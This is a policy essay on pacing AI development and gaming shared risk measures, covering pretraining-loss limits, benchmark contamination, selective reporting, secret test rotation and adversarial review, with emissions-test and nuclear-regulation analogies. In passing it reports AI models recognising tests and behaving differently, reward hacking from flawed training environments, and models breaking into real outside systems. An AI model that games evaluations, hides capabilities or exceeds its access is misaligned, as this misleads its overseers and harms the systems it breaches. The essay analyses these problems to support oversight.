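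Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, developers could use the loss as a warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. He proposed "common limits" based on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called, on 30 November, for agreed limits and for safeguards before each step up.

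Loss measures capability, not risk. In the ransom example, it might help experts judge whether a model could get criminals into a network, but it doesn't show how many criminals there are or how much damage they do. It also doesn't reflect safeguards, since a model has the same loss whether its developer sells it to anyone or only to vetted customers. That choice changed Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber harm by a factor of about 200. A limit on loss therefore can't replace a risk estimate, but any indicator in a shared method would have some of the same problems.

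### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

One limitation is that it does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

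| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

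Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under a limit. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download, so he could measure their losses himself. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability from its loss and release date. He measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is a different index from Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as a single scale combining many benchmarks.

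At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight scores overall. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On these figures, a limit on loss would only about halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to companies that keep their models closed. The estimate could also be too low if a limit were in place, because developers would then have more reason to invest in later training.

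OpenAI's history suggests the missing share can be much larger than half. Its loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Nearly all the progress in that period came from later training, although pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Over a similar period, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast in two years as in the previous two. It also found that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

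Developers could also respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developer did not intend. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and that it has evidence, which Kaplan calls preliminary, that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right about reinforcement learning, limiting pretraining could increase the risk even if every developer reported its pretraining honestly, much as the Federal Reserve's stress tests may have pushed banks towards risks that the tests didn't cover.

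Lawmakers have already run into this problem with training compute. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress comes from pretraining ever larger models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A law that applied only above that figure would not have covered them.

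### Making a good model look bad

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer can game the measure by changing how it trains a model so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. He thinks this would cost almost nothing.

A developer could make its model look less capable by training it to put 6% of its probability on a token that never occurs. The probability of every real token would fall by 6%, which would add about 0.06 to the loss. That equals the gap between 0.76, where models began solving open mathematical problems, and 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to begin. The order of the real tokens would stay the same, so the developer could block the useless token afterwards and recover the full model.

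*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example, which Ivanov also uses. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to words that do occur. Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would catch this, because they could read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out any ability the developer had hidden.

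It isn't always clear what counts as gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, change how it divides text into tokens, or add data that happens to raise the loss in a way that brief retraining can't undo. Each could have a good engineering reason. An auditor would have to decide whether the company would have made the same choice without the limit, which is hard to tell from the code.

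Differences in tokenization can also distort loss per token when nobody is gaming it. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second looks much closer to the limit. A limit on loss per token would therefore bind Anthropic first, and any developer could move further from the limit by switching to longer tokens.

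This is easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead. In response to the criticism, OpenAI staff said that the adjustment was not hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. A harder problem is that each company currently measures loss on its own private code. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, so only the trends are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily prepare one set of text for everyone. That would make the figures comparable, but a poor choice of text would distort them all.

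Losses can also rank models in the wrong order without any gaming. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. For example, a model that answers every yes-or-no question correctly, but gives each correct answer a probability of only 60%, has a loss of 0.51. A model that gives each of its answers a probability of 99%, but gets one question in ten wrong, has a lower loss of 0.47.

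Manheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its result on a known text. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he thinks loss is very easy to game, because a developer could surely raise the loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

Both are probably right, because how easily a developer can game loss depends on whether it wants the loss to be lower or higher. A developer generally has to build a better predictor to lower its model's loss on unseen text. This helps explain why loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Raising the loss only requires making something worse. Pretraining loss earned its good record while developers wanted it to be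 low, so that record is weak evidence of what would happen under a limit that rewarded a high loss.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice egregious gaming and the companies to amend the standard. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

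With several measures, a developer has to manipulate more than one number, but each new measure needs a definition that companies can't easily stretch. For instance, a limit on the computing power used to make models more capable would give companies an incentive to relabel that work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) wrote a definition meant to withstand this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count some harmless work as capability work than let real capability work escape the limit, which makes the limit harder to game but discourages some useful research.

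### Three routes to a flattering number

People have been gaming benchmarks for longer than loss limits, and most of them were developers who wanted higher scores. A developer can distort a score by training on material similar to the test, choosing which version or setting to report, or testing with too little effort.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents some of this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, training on such data improved a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%. A higher score after such training partly reflects familiarity with one site's users, though a company may have a good reason to train on what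 people ask.

Benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data, often without anyone intending it. Researchers call this *contamination*. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured its effect on a quality-adjusted index of AI prices built on benchmark scores. Dropping the benchmarks flagged as contaminated left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the index's yearly trend by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6, compared with a measured fall in prices of 0.73 log points a year.

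Zhu's result matters for risk estimates because these estimates also convert scores into quantities. A developer might point out that its ranking hardly changes when suspect benchmarks are excluded, but its risk estimate could still be on the wrong side of a tolerance.

A developer can game a test without any special training by choosing which result to report. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed some companies to test many versions and publish only the score they liked. The organisation behind the site disputed parts of the analysis, but the effect of selection can be calculated without it. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would typically be two standard deviations above the average. A rule that prescribes the test but not the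 version or the number of attempts therefore allows method shopping within that test.

Settings other than the number of attempts also matter. Kaplan notes that even the format of an evaluation can change a model's loss. A developer can also choose to test a model with or without its safeguards. Both results may be informative, but a report that gives only one may mislead.

A model scores lower when testers put in too little effort, even if the model itself is unchanged. On the simulated network, for example, AI agents did worse with a smaller computing budget. Limited access can have the same effect. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about an Anthropic model released in 2024, argued that the British government's AI testers seemed to have had only shallow access to the model. Ordinary users, with far more time and newer techniques, might then find dangerous abilities that the testers had missed.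 Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

That criticism's claim of shallow access was based on what Anthropic had not said, and it included no example of a dangerous ability that the testers had missed. The effect of the computing budget also does not show that any developer tested lightly on purpose. Deliberate light testing would be hard to prove, because a half-hearted test and a harmless model both produce a low score. Models that recognise a test and behave differently during it can also bias the result without any developer intending it.

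### When developers want a low score

Most of the evidence on gaming from leaderboards applies only in part to tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers usually have the opposite incentive on those tests. A high score on a commercial benchmark attracts customers and investors, while a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities may bring extra safeguards or a delay. A company that sells security software is an exception, since it may want to advertise how well its model hacks.

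Selective reporting carries over most directly, because a developer can pick the lowest result as easily as the highest. Suppose a model's true success rate on the break-in test is 30%. In a set of ten attempts, it has a 15% chance of succeeding at most once. If the developer runs five such sets and reports only the lowest-scoring one, the chance that the reported set shows at most one success rises to 55%. Because every attempt is genuine, nothing in the report would look wrong unless the developer also had to include the other four sets.

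When test answers leak into training data by accident, they make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Deliberate gaming of a dangerous-capability test would lower the score, for example by training the model to refuse the tasks in the test. A regulator who reasoned directly from leaderboard contamination would therefore conclude that scores were too high, even when gaming had made them too low.

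A lower test score after a change in training may or may not mean lower risk. For example, a developer might remove instructions for breaking into networks from a model's training data. If the model then can't help criminals, no matter how they word their requests, and can't easily relearn the material, the lower score reflects a lower risk. If the developer removed only the techniques that appear in the test, the score falls but criminals can still get help with other techniques. The developer has done much the same thing in both cases, so a regulator can't tell them apart without trying tasks that the test leaves out.

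Leaderboards offer almost no evidence about testing with too little effort, because companies competing for first place have every reason to give their models the best tools and plenty of computing power. When a low score is better for business, as it can be in a dangerous-capability test, a developer could save money and avoid safeguards by giving its model a single attempt, a small budget and no specialist software. This may be the easiest way to game such a test.

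Commercial pressure somewhat limits gaming. Customers pay for capable models, so a developer that wants a low risk score usually has to hide an ability during the test but keep it in the product. An inspector could look for this mismatch. For example, if models with a certain score on programming benchmarks usually complete half of their break-in attempts, and a new model with the same score completes only a tenth, the inspector should investigate the difference.

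The same check could help with a limit on loss. In Ivanov's data, a model's loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability scores, so a model far more capable than its loss suggested would stand out. An inspector still could not assume that the developer had raised the loss on purpose, because OpenAI's o3 would also have stood out, as a result of reinforcement learning.

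## Changing or withholding parts of the method

A developer can train its model to refuse the tasks in a break-in test only if it knows, or can guess, what they are. A regulator could therefore change the scenarios, tests or risk models from one round of estimates to the next (*rotation*), or keep some of them secret until the developer has finished its model. Both make gaming harder, but they do little about a mistake that the old and new versions share.

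### Drawing three scenarios from ten

Suppose a developer has enough staff to tune its model to three attack scenarios. The model would cause $60 million of damage a year in each scenario, but tuning lowers the reported figure to $20 million. The regulator tests three scenarios and averages the results. If it uses the same three every year, the developer tunes its model to all of them, and the reported average is $20 million.

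Suppose the regulator publishes a list of ten scenarios and draws three at random once the developer can no longer change the model. If the developer has tuned its model to three of the ten, it will on average have tuned to 30% of the scenarios drawn. There are 120 ways to choose three scenarios from ten, so the chance that it has tuned to all three drawn is 1 in 120.

| Tuned scenarios among the three drawn | Chance | Reported estimate |
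|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | $60 million |
| One | 52.5% | $47 million |
| Two | 17.5% | $33 million |
| Three | 0.8% | $20 million |

The average estimate rises from $20 million to $48 million, which is much closer to the truth. But if the tolerance is $50 million, one tuned scenario is enough to pass, and the developer still passes 71% of the time. If the regulator used the highest of the three results instead of their average, the developer would pass only once in 120 draws. However, the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

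The protection also depends on how much the developer knows. If the regulator had kept its list secret and picked the ten from 100 plausible scenarios, a developer that tuned to three guesses would cover 3% of the draw on average. If the developer knows the list, tuning to three scenarios covers 30%. Tuning to six covers 60%, and if it tunes to all ten, the random draw no longer matters.

Using a secret list gradually reveals it, so someone has to keep writing new scenarios. Suppose the developer learns which three scenarios came up in each round, keeps its earlier tuning, and adds the new ones. If the regulator returns used scenarios to the pool, the developer will on average have covered 1 − 0.7ʳ of the pool after r rounds, which is 30% after one round, 66% after three and 83% after five. If the regulator retires used scenarios instead, only four of the ten will remain by the third round.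 A developer that knew which four could tune to three of them and cover 75% of the draw on average.

### When secrecy deters and when it backfires

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would choose. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts this argument and describes how American law schools gamed the published formula behind the *U.S. News* rankings, for instance by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates. The magazine responded by signalling that it would reveal less about its method.

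Secrecy works only if the penalty is large enough. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests to policing speeding drivers. Police who can watch only part of a road must decide whether to tell drivers which part.

A regulator that can test only three of ten scenarios can likewise keep its selection secret or announce it. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $1 million per scenario, and the regulator fines it $5 million for each tested scenario left unprotected. If the selection is secret, the average fine for leaving a scenario unprotected is $1.5 million (30% of $5 million), so the developer protects against all ten. If the fine is only $2 million, the average falls to $0.6 million, and the developer protects against none. The regulator would then do better to announce the three scenarios, because the developer would protect against those to avoid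 a certain fine of $2 million each.

It could do better still by announcing five scenarios and secretly testing three of them. Each of the five would then have a 60% chance of a test and an average fine of $1.2 million, so the developer would protect against all five. In related work on policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) found that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime.

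Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning difficult. By the same logic, a regulator may get more from a published test than from a secret one if its penalties are weak or if developers find safeguards very expensive.

Ederer and colleagues study uncertainty about how much each part of a test will count. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the worker knows how much each task will count towards pay, they put too much effort into the easier one. If the employer chooses at random which task will count more, a worker who dislikes risk divides their effort more evenly to insure against either outcome. The employer has to pay higher wages in return, because workers want compensation for the uncertainty.

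A transparent scheme is better if any of these holds:

- The worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The worker does not mind risk enough to hedge.
- The employer has little need for balanced effort.

The uncertain scheme does best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. It also does best when measurement errors on the two tasks are small or tend to move together, because dividing pay between the tasks would then do little to reduce the effect of those errors on the worker's pay.

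Balance matters for AI safeguards because criminals will use whichever attack a developer has left open. It is less clear whether developers dislike risk enough to balance their safeguards. A company that depends on one flagship model may dread a failed test and prepare for everything, while a company with many products may accept an occasional failure and keep putting all its effort into whatever is easiest to fix.

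Fear of failure can also go too far. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, model a bank that knows more about a risky asset than its regulator does. The regulator has only a rough forecast of what the asset would be worth in a crisis, and the bank wants to buy the asset even when that would be bad for society. If the regulator reveals a forecast good enough to pass, the bank buys the asset even when it knows the forecast is wrong. If the regulator keeps the forecast secret, the bank has to use its own knowledge to judge its chance of passing, p. It buys only if

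p × (gain from the asset) ≥ (1 − p) × (cost of failing).

An AI developer might face a similar choice. If it would gain $100 million by releasing a model and lose $300 million by failing the test, it needs at least a 75% chance of passing, so it would shelve a safe and useful model with a 70% chance. A rival that would lose only $25 million by failing would go ahead with a 20% chance.

The regulator can encourage the cautious developer by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that in their model, a regulator free to choose the pass mark always does better by hiding its forecast than by revealing it in full. But an easier test also encourages the reckless rival. If firms differ enough and all face the same pass mark, revealing the forecast is better. This weakens the case for secrecy under a shared method, because a single risk tolerance would apply to every developer.

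Partial disclosure sometimes does better than full secrecy. For example, a regulator could tell banks only which assets score very highly in its forecast. Banks then become more careful with everything else, although they may buy the high-scoring assets recklessly. Leitner and Williams also warn that publishing results for hypothetical loan portfolios, as the Federal Reserve did, could lead banks to crowd into similar loans.

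Secrecy is useful in this model because the bank knows things that the regulator doesn't. AI developers also know more about their models than outsiders do, but they are sometimes surprised by what those models can do. If a developer doesn't know that its model can carry out a certain attack, hiding the test won't make it more careful about that attack.

### Mistakes that survive a change of test

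The ten scenarios in the regulator's pool may all have the same fault, such as the short time limit that led every developer to report $20 million instead of $60 million. Drawing a different three each year would not correct this error, because every possible draw would give $20 million. Secrecy could make the error last longer, since outsiders can't question a time limit they don't know about.

A new test reveals the mistake only if it rests on different assumptions, as a longer trial with volunteers would. Replacing the test in this way is like requiring an alternative risk model, except that the two estimates come a year apart. Developers will have released new AI models in that time, and people could easily attribute any jump in the estimates to the new models.

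What a regulator should change therefore depends on whether it wants to prevent gaming or find a shared mistake. New tasks of the same kind make it harder to tune a model to the test. To find a shared mistake, the regulator would have to change things that developers have less reason to game, such as the time limit, the expert panel or the source of the incident records.

### Europe's new car test

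European car emissions tests show what can happen when a regulator replaces a test that companies have known for years. Since 2009 the EU has limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

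Their employer, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), is a research organisation that has tracked the gap for years. According to ICCT (2024), the official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, while their on-road emissions fell by only 5.8%.

If carmakers were tuning their cars to a known test, as they very likely were, we would expect the gap to grow. But gaming does not account for the whole gap. No laboratory test reproduces everything that affects fuel use on the road, and changes in how people drive could also widen the gap.

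In September 2017 the EU began to replace its old test, the NEDC, with the WLTP, which was designed to be closer to real driving. The *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) concluded that the switch had roughly halved the gap. The gap had reached about 40% by 2017 and was 21.2% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021.

The switch could have produced most of that improvement without any change to the cars. Emissions are on average about 21% higher in the new test than in the old one. A car that emitted 100 grams per kilometre (g/km) in the old test and 140 on the road would emit about 121 in the new test. The gap would fall from 40% to about 16% (140/121 is about 1.16), though the car would still emit 140 g/km on the road.

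The European Commission considers the 21.2% compatible with the 16% it had expected. Its data covered only about 7% of the cars registered that year, and those cars were heavier than average. Weighting the cars by the distance they travelled lowers the figure to 18.1%.

The gap has since started to grow again. Earlier ICCT studies, which used fuel records that drivers entered on a German website, found that it rose from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. In a newer analysis, Díaz and colleagues found a smaller gap in the drivers' records, but it still rose, from 11% in 2021 to 12% in 2023. Fuel meters in about 8 million cars showed a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. That is an increase of half a percentage point a year, compared with about two points a year under the old test. However, two years is too short to show that the new test is harder to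 game.

### What measurement on the road added

The meters are a separate reform from the new test. Since 2021, almost every new combustion-engine car in the EU has had to carry a meter that records the car's fuel use and distance travelled. Regulators no longer have to rely on drivers' own records to check the laboratory figures.

The meters revealed a much larger error in the official figures for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or an engine. Under the new test, these figures depend on a *utility factor*, the share of the distance that drivers are expected to cover on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 g/km when it uses its engine and nothing when it uses its battery. With an expected electric share of 80%, its official figure is 30 g/km. If drivers drive only 30% of the distance on electricity, its actual average is 105 g/km.

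According to Díaz and colleagues, plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure on the road in 2021 and about five times by 2023. The latest official data, which the European Environment Agency (2026) published on 3 September 2026, cover 9.9 million cars and vans first registered between 2021 and 2024. From these data, T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, calculated in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km in the test. Conventional cars emitted 169 g/km on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

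This is a common-mode error. Officials put one mistaken assumption into the test, and it lowered the figures for every carmaker's plug-in hybrids, whether or not the carmaker was trying to game the test. Switching to a new test did not prevent the error, and measuring its full size required data on how drivers used their cars.

Measurement has not closed the gap, because carmakers still only have to meet their limits in the laboratory. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars fell by 28% on average, while their road emissions fell by 15%. Battery electric cars accounted for most of the improvement on the road. Without them, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

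The EU could use the meters to change carmakers' incentives. The Commission must assess by the end of 2026 whether it can adjust a carmaker's results from 2030 if the gap between its laboratory and road emissions grows. Díaz and colleagues think an adjustment could start in 2027. Suppose a carmaker's limit is 100 g/km and its cars emit 18% more on the road, or 118 g/km. If the gap grew to 25%, regulators could lower the limit to 94.4 g/km, which would keep road emissions at 118 g/km. The carmaker would gain nothing from an improvement that appeared only in the laboratory.

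Officials have also started to correct the utility factor, with one change in 2025 and another due in 2027. T&E reported in September 2026 that carmakers were lobbying to cancel the second change. Those who benefit from an error may be able to delay its correction even when the error is widely known.

An AI regulator could do something similar for common crimes, though not for a catastrophe that has never happened. If the break-in test suggested that a model rarely helped attackers, but investigators kept finding that successful attackers had used it, the regulator could raise that developer's next risk estimate.

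### Running the old and new methods side by side

Changing a method makes it harder to follow risk over time. New combustion and hybrid cars averaged 146 g/km in the old emissions test in 2009 and about 143 g/km in the new test in 2022, an apparent fall of only 2%. On the old test's scale, the 2022 average is 118 g/km, a fall of 19.5%.

Researchers can convert the figures because they know roughly how results on the two tests compare. The estimated fall depends heavily on the conversion factor. If results were 15% higher on the new test than on the old one, instead of 21% higher, the fall would be about 15%. If they were 25% higher, it would be about 22%.

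An AI regulator could work out its own conversion factor by applying both methods to the same AI models for at least one round. Suppose the old method gives an estimate of $40 million for last year's model and $50 million for this year's, and the new method gives $75 million for this year's. The first $10 million of the increase comes from the change in model, and the other $25 million comes from the change in method. Without the old method's estimate for this year's model, the whole $35 million increase would seem to come from the model.

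Running both methods can also help detect gaming. If most developers' estimates rise by about half under the new method and one developer's triples, that developer may have tuned its model to the old test. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a model that is unusually good at something only the new test covers, but an inspector would know which developer to examine.

The old and new methods have to overlap before the old test becomes useless, as Cybench did after about a year. If the best models all score close to full marks, a conversion factor based on their results would be very little help in assessing the most dangerous ones. Running two methods also costs more, but only in rounds when the method changes.

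### Fairness, luck and leaks

Leitner and Williams report that banks objected to the Federal Reserve's secret models partly because they felt that even their best efforts to prepare could end in an unexpected and costly failure. AI developers could reasonably make the same complaint, since a company should be able to find out what the law requires before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

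One compromise is to treat the method like an exam, where students know the syllabus but not the questions. Ederer and colleagues cite Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who made this comparison in 2004 when they argued for more randomness in how the English health service assessed hospitals. An AI regulator could publish the kinds of harm it covers, the risk tolerance and the rule for combining results, but withhold the individual tasks. If it released the tasks after each round, a developer that failed could challenge them, but the regulator would need new tasks for the next round.

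Random draws also make estimates less comparable, and comparability was the main reason for a shared method. If each developer gets its own draw, two identical models can receive different estimates because one was tested on harder scenarios. Giving every developer the same draw avoids this, but developers release models months apart, and later ones may find out which scenarios were drawn. The regulator would probably need several sets of scenarios that it had already checked for equal difficulty.

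Leaks are hard to prevent. If the testers run the tasks on a model hosted on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read the tasks in its logs. A leak to one company can also make a secret test less fair than a published one, because its competitors don't get the same help.

AI researchers already withhold test material, mostly to keep it out of training data. But secrecy does not prevent deliberate gaming when the company that trains the model also holds the test, as OpenAI does with the private code it uses to measure loss. Having an outside organisation write the test does not always solve the problem. Epoch AI built a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, and acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI held back some material to check the results.

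At the workshop on AI risk modelling described by Jackson and colleagues, participants worried that developers would game benchmarks and under-report their results. They welcomed more open-ended tests, such as the simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. A model is probably harder to tune to these networks than to a fixed set of questions, because testers can rearrange a network and an attacker can get through it in many ways. The participants also worried about models that recognise when they are being tested. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't solve that problem, since a model may recognise a test it has never seen.

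## Adversarial review of risk estimates

In the ransom example, a short time limit made every developer's estimate too low. Someone had to ask whether the limit made sense, because new test tasks would not have corrected it. In an *adversarial review*, people try to show that an estimate is too low. They can find a mistake that every developer shares if they are free to question the prescribed method as well as how the developer applied it.

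### What a compliance audit would miss

A compliance audit checks that a developer followed the method. In the ransom example, the auditor would confirm that the developer ran the break-in test for the prescribed hour, copied the score correctly and multiplied the figures for the four stages. All five developers would pass the audit with an estimate of $20 million. An adversarial reviewer would question the assumption that criminals give up after an hour. The reviewer would run the test for a day and report that attacks succeed 1.5% of the time rather than 0.5%.

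Audits are still useful. They can catch a developer that reports only its best set of test runs, and a company can predict what an auditor will look for. Florida's inspections of hurricane models are closer to audits, because specialists judge each model against published standards.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If that is right, a clean audit could give people unwarranted confidence in a method.

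In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a survey about the model as a negative one, an error an auditor could have caught. It also objected that the argument overlooked AI that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it, and that the survey was too small and too badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

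### From access to publication

Reviewers first need access to the logs of failed tests and the objections staff raised internally, as well as the finished report. Just gathering this material can expose mistakes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed in July that its models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

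Reviewers should make their own estimate before they see the developer's, because people tend to adjust towards a number they already heard. Suppose a reviewer's evidence points to $60 million, but the reviewer knows the developer reported $20 million and settles halfway between the two on a log scale. The result is about $35 million, which is below a $50 million tolerance. To prevent this, reviewers could submit their figure and assumptions to the regulator before opening the developer's report.

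The reviewers then write the case that the developer's estimate is too low. Each objection should name an assumption, give evidence against it and show how much the estimate would change. Otherwise, a determined reviewer could make almost any estimate look too low by slightly raising many of the quantities that are multiplied to produce it. Even a careful case is one-sided by design, so a regulator shouldn't simply replace the developer's estimate with the reviewers'.

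The developer replies in writing, and can accept an objection or produce evidence against it. Suppose the reviewer argues that criminals make 260 attempts a year rather than 200, and that the test should last a day. The developer accepts the new number of attempts, which raises its estimate to $26 million, but says real attackers rarely persist for a day. Publishing the original review alongside any later version lets readers see what the reply changed. METR did this in May, when it published one review of Anthropic's report as received and another of the expected revision.

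At the end of the review, the regulator publishes whatever remains in dispute. In this example, the estimate is $26 million, or $78 million if the longer test is right. The tolerance lies between the two figures, so someone other than the developer or the reviewer has to decide on the time limit.

This procedure can make a shared method safer than it appeared in the earlier comparison with separate methods. If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing the bad time limit, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Publishing that objection allows all five developers to correct their estimates. If the developers use separate methods, an objection to one method may not apply to the others.

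### The regulator's own models of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) routinely makes risk estimates separate from those of American nuclear power plant operators. The operators' models trace chains of failures from an event such as a burst pipe to a damaged reactor core. The NRC has its own models of the same plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, which Idaho National Laboratory builds to a common pattern.

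When inspectors find a serious fault, such as a pump that would not have started, NRC analysts can use these models to calculate how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. The NRC classes an increase of less than one in a million as very minor. An increase of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 leads to much closer supervision. The operator, which has a reason to prefer a low estimate, can present its own calculation before the NRC decides.

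At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the NRC and the plant's operator, Duke Energy, disagreed about one input: the chance that the Jocassee dam upstream would fail. Duke had assumed that a failure was very unlikely. NRC analysts looked at the record of similar dams and estimated a failure rate more than ten times as high. The NRC pressed Duke to study again the flood that a dam failure would cause, and Duke added protection, although the process took years.

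In 2010 the NRC found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska had inadequate flood defences. Over the operator's objections, it estimated that the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The operator had improved the defences by June 2011, when the Missouri River surrounded the plant. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling, so the flood does not prove that the NRC prevented an accident.

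These cases show that a regulator with its own analysis can make operators act, but they don't show how often it catches errors. The NRC's models also aren't fully independent of the operators' models. Its analysts get the details of each plant from the operator and compare their model with the operator's, which helps them correct errors but can also carry errors from one model to the other. The NRC's models also share a common design and much of their data on equipment failures, so a mistake in either would affect its checks on many plants at once.

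### Earthquake experts with assigned roles

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute worked for the industry. At some sites, Livermore's average estimate was about ten times the Institute's.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to conduct such studies. The committee concluded in its 1997 report that much of the gap came from how the teams had questioned experts and combined their answers, rather than from disagreement about earthquakes. Livermore had already questioned its experts again with a better procedure, and its estimates had moved much closer to the institute's, though this does not prove that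 they became more accurate.

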